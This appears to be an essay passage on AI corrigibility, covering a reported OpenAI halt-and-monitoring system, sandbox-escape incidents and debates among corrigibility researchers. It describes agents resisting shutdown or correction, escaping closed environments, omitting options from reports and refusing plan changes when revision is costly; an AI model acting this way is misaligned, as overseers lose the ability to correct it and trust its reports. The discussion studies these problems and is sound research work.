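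Companies can also stop a model by cutting off its ability to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on keeping models in closed environments and monitoring them. It considers alignment alone too unreliable to prevent harm at that stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after models in a cybersecurity test escaped a closed environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

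The halt mechanism is a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It keeps track of every research job that uses a model, including the training and testing of agents, and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself.
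2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them on every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is restored. An agent therefore can't free itself by disabling the system. But a fault in Control Room can also halt OpenAI's most advanced research.

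The model has no part in these steps. It doesn't have to notice a message, understand it or agree with it, so the halt works equally well whether an agent forgets instructions or disobeys them. Researchers also don't have to build a stop function into each program, which matters because Khan's tests showed that such functions fail easily.

Control Room is a "stop now" command. Cutting off the output stops the agent from choosing new actions, but jobs it has already started elsewhere can carry on. An agent that made a booking every ten seconds could also make three more while the stored permission was still valid. The model can't tidy up because it can't produce any output, so somebody else has to deal with whatever the agent leaves behind.

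The organiser couldn't use it in any case. As of November 2026, it covered all research jobs that used OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research. OpenAI says its services for customers have their own arrangements for shutting models down. An ordinary customer usually stops an agent by pressing a button in the product and relying on the software behind it.

### How long it takes somebody to decide

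The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to intervene. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was training on search tasks found a gap in its closed environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two more barriers.

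The full delay before an agent stops is the time it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do, and carry out the halt. If detection takes 15 minutes and the decision takes two and a half hours, a 35-second halt is less than half a percent of the total. To stop such an agent much sooner, OpenAI would have to let the monitor pause the job before a person decides whether it may continue.

An organiser who has changed her mind doesn't have this problem, because she has already decided. But if her agent has misunderstood her, or has quietly carried on with Leeds, she has to find that out before she can correct it. If she checks its work once a day, it could spend most of a day making bookings in the wrong city, even if it would have stopped quickly when asked.

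## Does accepting plan changes amount to corrigibility?

An organiser who can redirect her agent at any point already has much of what people want from corrigibility. In Doom Debates' *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, the host uses the word for an AI that has superhuman power over the world and still obeys new instructions from humans. By that definition, an agent that follows "make it York" is corrigible on a small scale. The argument for this view runs roughly as follows:

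1. Most correction arrives as plan changes. An organiser who dislikes what her agent is doing tells it to do something else. She doesn't retrain it.
2. An agent that reliably takes in plan changes leaves its errors fixable.
3. Keeping errors fixable is a large part of what corrigibility is for.
4. So the ability to take in plan changes is a real part of corrigibility.

Premise 1 is true if one simply counts corrections. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) treat even an ordinary order as a correction. In one of their examples, an agent told to draw cats understands the order as fixing a mistake in its behaviour, namely that it wasn't drawing cats. "Make it York" would then fix the mistake of organising a workshop in Leeds. But they also want the agent to help its principal modify the agent's goals and architecture. If the agent habitually picks halls without lifts,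 the organiser can change the hall every time, but the habit will remain until a developer retrains the model. That kind of correction is rare, but it affects every later workshop.

Premise 2 holds only for errors that she finds in time. The agent could follow every message and still write reports that hide the second caterer. Some errors also need action before anyone gives an instruction. Potham and Harms describe an agent that notices an open refrigerator door. If the principal wanted the door open, she can reopen it, but she can't recover spoiled food. So the agent closes the door and tells her, whereas an agent that only waited for instructions would let the food spoil.

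Premise 3 is hard to dispute, and the ability matters even for an agent with perfect motives. If the agent can't trace which parts of the plan depended on the city, it will send the speakers to Leeds however much it wants to be corrected. So the conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that an agent with this ability has the rest of corrigibility.

### Obedience without a model of the human

Classical planners have the best record of accepting changes. MAPGEN accepted edits from staff throughout years of rover operations and did nothing to discourage them. But its model covered activities, power and time and contained nothing about scientists, so it could not have found a plan for discouraging their edits. For much the same reason, people can switch off a Go program mid-game, however well it plays.

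An agent planning a workshop needs some model of the organiser, at least enough to tell that "make it York" refers to the workshop and not the speakers' dinner. Once it can predict what she will ask for, it can also find actions that make some requests less likely, as the agent that booked the non-refundable hall did. MAPGEN's record is good evidence that software can absorb changes, but almost no evidence about whether a more capable agent would let them happen.

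Designers could try to keep the planner ignorant of the organiser by dividing the system into two components. One would read her messages and turn them into goals, and the other would search for plans without knowing anything about her. A search that can't represent her future messages can't plan to prevent them, but it also couldn't choose the refundable hall in case she changed her mind. It would still need her budget and available dates, and a capable search might infer much more from those. A language model that both reads the messages and writes the plan has no such division.

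### Giving up a subgoal

An agent that does model the organiser may accept the move to York only because it doesn't conflict with anything the agent cares about. Suppose its final goal is to get as many people as possible into workshops, and holding the event in Leeds is only a subgoal. The agent will agree to York if York draws as many people, but it might look for a way round an instruction to cap attendance at 20. Somebody who had seen only the first change would think the agent was corrigible. A better test would ask for changes that set back the agent's suspected final goal, and would record what the agent does before each request as well as after it.

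The expectation that agents will protect their final goals comes from the instrumental convergence thesis. This thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Philosophers dispute how much of this is true. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the fear that AI will seek power and disempower humanity. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim about keeping goals unchanged in particular. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one.

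If that is right, an agent that let the organiser replace its goal would not be irrational. But the agent in the earlier example booked the non-refundable hall while it still had its original goal, and the booking served that goal. An agent that maximises its expected score will make such a booking whether or not rationality requires it. Hudson adds that many partially learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates. This is a problem because partially learned goals are the ones that most need correcting.

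### A mind made of subgoals

If agents give up subgoals easily, perhaps designers should build agents that have only subgoals, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) propose in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*. Someone whose only final goal is a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if she goes out for cocoa powder as a step towards the cake, she has to leave the oven, eggs and milk intact, or the cocoa will be no use to her. A subgoal therefore carries unstated constraints against making other subgoals harder.

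In a restaurant the constraints go further. A chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order and shares the kitchen with other chefs. So the chef avoids ruining tools, keeps the counters clear and puts the eggs where the others will look for them. (Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* also notes that a subgoal far down a chain must not trample the goals above it, but uses the point to argue that aiming at a final goal is hardly more constraining.)

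Wentworth and Lorell hope that many different final goals lead to roughly the same constraints. In symbols, each subgoal would be to

maximise f(x) subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, gₖ(x) ≤ 0,

where f measures progress on the subgoal and each g measures one way of interfering with other subgoals. If the g's are much the same whatever the final goal is, an agent could obey them without having a final goal at all. It would stay out of the way of most things that people want to do, and keep its work predictable and visible to them. So far this is an outline, and finding the exact form of the constraints is the first item on their list of research to do.

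The proposal describes the attitude an organiser would want. "Hold it in Leeds" is a subgoal, and the agent should drop it once it no longer serves a higher goal. But in the discussion of the proposal, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the chefs cooperate because they all work for the same restaurant. Harms agreed that an agent would want its own parts to be corrigible, as a person wants an obedient arm. The hard part is building an AI that remains corrigible in this way when it is far more powerful than the person it belongs to.

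Harms at first predicted that an agent without a final goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would do so only in ways that left other people's plans unharmed. Harms liked this idea but pointed out that such an agent need not have a principal. Suppose the organiser wants to move to York and the Leeds venue wants to keep its booking. The agent would try not to obstruct either of them and would have no reason to give the organiser the final say.

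Harms also thinks constraints are usually either so loose that the agent can get around them or so tight that it can't do anything. A corrigible agent can avoid this problem by checking with its principal whenever an action looks unusually hard to reverse.

Other commenters found cases where the kitchen analogy doesn't hold. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation makes every other chef's work impossible for a while, for the good of the restaurant. One commenter recalled a friend playing loud dance music on a camping trip. The rest of the group saw no harm because nobody was around for hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons. Constraints of this kind protect only those whose plans the agent considers, and an agent strong enough to manage without anyone's cooperation might not consider many others' plans.

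I think the explanation of why subgoals are easy to revise holds up better than the proposal to build an agent that has only subgoals. A chef revises a subgoal when the restaurant needs something different, so an agent with no equivalent of the restaurant or its owner would have trouble knowing when to revise.

### Caring about more than the result

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) traces the difficulty to the kind of preferences an agent has. An agent with preferences only about future states judges a plan by the state of the world after the plan ends, often long after. People have other kinds of preferences too. If a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to swap back, this is self-defeating if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table, but it makes sense if the customer enjoys making the waiter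 run back and forth.

Byrnes argues that being able to switch an AI off depends on how events unfold over time, not just on some future state. An AI that wanted humans to end up in control could take power now and hand it back later, but not if it wanted them to remain in control throughout. Similarly, an agent that cared only about the organiser being in charge on the day of the workshop could lock her out of her email until that morning.

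Byrnes sketches an AI that scores each plan on how well it fits the idea of ending up with lots of paperclips and how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average. A plan for the AI to rewrite itself so that it could resist shutdown would score very badly on the second criterion. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them.

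One commenter replied that earlier work on corrigibility had already used preferences about whole sequences of actions and observations, so having preferences about more than future states can't be enough by itself. Another asked how to combine the scores, since giving control enough weight to make the AI safe may make it useless. With less weight, the AI may still favour plans that make people slightly less likely to press the button, because each of these plans loses few points.

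A third commenter argued that what matters is whether the AI would switch off if people wanted it to, which depends on cases that may never arise. Likewise, an organiser who has never changed her mind about a plan can't tell from her agent's record whether it would have accepted the change.

Byrnes replied that he meant the sketch to rebut the claim that such approaches are doomed, not to offer a finished plan. He has since become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research.

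### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) avoids the problem of weights by giving the agent only one final goal, which is to help its principal correct and control it. Everything else is a subgoal of that. The agent organises the workshop because the organiser asked, and ignoring her would reduce her control over it. In an interview with Wilbin, recorded in October 2025, Harms argues that other goals give an AI reasons to resist shutdown.

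For such an agent, moving a workshop and accepting retraining are much the same, so people could learn something about its response to one from its response to the other. Potham and Harms propose testing this directly by having the principal give an order that conflicts with an earlier one and seeing which the model follows. They want to run their tests on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. At the time of the interview, essentially nobody had tested the idea.

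Harms originally hoped that an almost corrigible agent would help its developers remove its remaining faults, and also proposed a mathematical measure of corrigibility. Harms later added notes to the work reporting serious flaws in both. The measure subtracted one quantity from another, so an agent could raise its score by lowering the subtracted quantity, which meant producing outcomes that almost anyone would hate. Harms took more than a year to notice this. The mistake doesn't refute the aim, but it shows how easily a definition that sounds right can reward the opposite of what its author wanted.

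Harms also warns that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse, since it would serve whoever its principal was. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they count the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. In the same paper, they call for technical limits that block certain harmful actions no matter who orders them. The two positions are compatible only if the limits are not part of the agent's own goal, for example if a separate program checks its output.

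### When stability becomes a reason to refuse

An agent can also refuse a change because it keeps its plans stable by deducting points for the disruption of reworking them. Suppose the organiser of a workshop asks to move it from Leeds to York, and the agent estimates that York is worth 100 points to the organiser and Leeds 90. If the request comes on the first day, the agent deducts 4 points from York, which leaves 96, and moves the workshop. If it comes a week later, when the agent has made promises to a dozen people, the agent deducts 16 points, which leaves 84, and keeps the workshop in Leeds.

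In general, if V_new and V_old are the values of the two plans and C is the cost of revising, the agent refuses when

C > V_new − V_old.

The agent will therefore tend to refuse changes that come late or affect many people. The values are also its own estimates, and the organiser may know something the agent doesn't, for example that the roof of the Leeds hall leaks.

The designers could add a bonus B for following instructions, so that the agent refuses only when C > V_new − V_old + B. With a bonus of 50, it would move to York unless the cost C was above 60. But with any fixed bonus, the agent still refuses when C is high enough, and it can raise C itself by making more promises. A designer who applied Tewari's stability price to instructions would create this problem by accident. Byrnes's weighted average has a similar weakness, because a large enough gain in paperclips can outweigh a small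 loss of control.

### Deciding whether and deciding how

The remedy is to keep two decisions apart. The principal's change fixes which plans are allowed, and stability only ranks the allowed ones. Let A be the set of plans that carry out the instruction. The agent picks the plan π in A with the highest

V(π) − C(π).

With some invented figures for a completely new York plan, the choice looks like this:

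| Plan | Value | Cost of revising | Score | In A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Leeds | 90 | 0 | 90 | No |
| Repair the plan for York | 100 | 16 | 84 | Yes |
| Make a new plan for York | 103 | 24 | 79 | Yes |

The agent repairs the plan for York, even though Leeds has the highest score. If York has no free hall, A is empty, and the agent should tell the organiser instead of returning to Leeds. She can still ask it to weigh the costs. If she writes "York, unless switching costs more than £500" and switching would cost £600, the agent may keep Leeds because her instruction allows it.

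Much now depends on how the agent decides what belongs in A. If it looked at the costs first, it might conclude that a York-themed workshop in Leeds would satisfy her. It should decide what she meant before working out what each reading would cost, and if two readings are still plausible, it should ask her. But one of Byrnes's critics warns that a powerful enough optimiser will find a way round any constraint that isn't part of its objective. The rule stops an agent from refusing a change because its calculations favour refusing, but protects much less against an agent that badly wants to stay in Leeds.

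### Objections, strangers and two bosses

The organiser may also be wrong. Suppose she moves the workshop to York on the day of a rail strike she hasn't heard about. Every allowed plan is then bad, and the agent should tell her about the strike before complying. If she repeats the instruction, it should go ahead. Potham and Harms describe an agent that is supposed to throw away all the food in a pantry but gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent replaced the principal's choice with an outcome it preferred. It could have mentioned the tins and let the principal decide.

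But an objection can also be a way of blocking the change. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) points out that an AI can prevent a shutdown by disabling the button or by persuading its supervisor not to press it. Byrnes finds no principled line in the literature between advising someone and manipulating them, and suspects there may not be one. Even a plain fact can change what a person wants. For example, telling the organiser about the cancellation fee might change their mind about York.

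Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising the AI for any change in a person's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits this would discourage it even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes also considers an AI that doesn't care what its listener ends up believing, but expects it to be bad at explaining anything difficult.

For a workshop, a cruder rule may be good enough, under which the agent states the main costs of both cities once and its score doesn't depend on which one she picks. That rule would be much less adequate for an AI advising people on questions where they have no settled view and could be led to almost any answer.

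The rule also depends on the instruction coming from someone entitled to give it, so the agent has to check that before it works out A.

Two people may both be entitled to direct the agent. If the organiser wants York and her dean sets a budget of £2,000, the agent can look for a plan that satisfies both. If the dean insists on Leeds, no plan can satisfy both. The agent must not break the tie by favouring the existing plan, because that would always benefit whoever wanted to leave things as they were. Unless somebody has decided in advance whose instructions take priority, the agent should make no more bookings and ask the two of them to settle it. Potham and Harms list conflicts between stakeholders and unclear authority among the things to test, and leave AI systems with several principals to later research.

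The rule also applies only once a message arrives. An agent that has to follow every instruction, but would still prefer Leeds, has more reason to keep the organiser from asking for a change. It could do this without disobeying her, for example by leaving York's best halls out of its weekly report.
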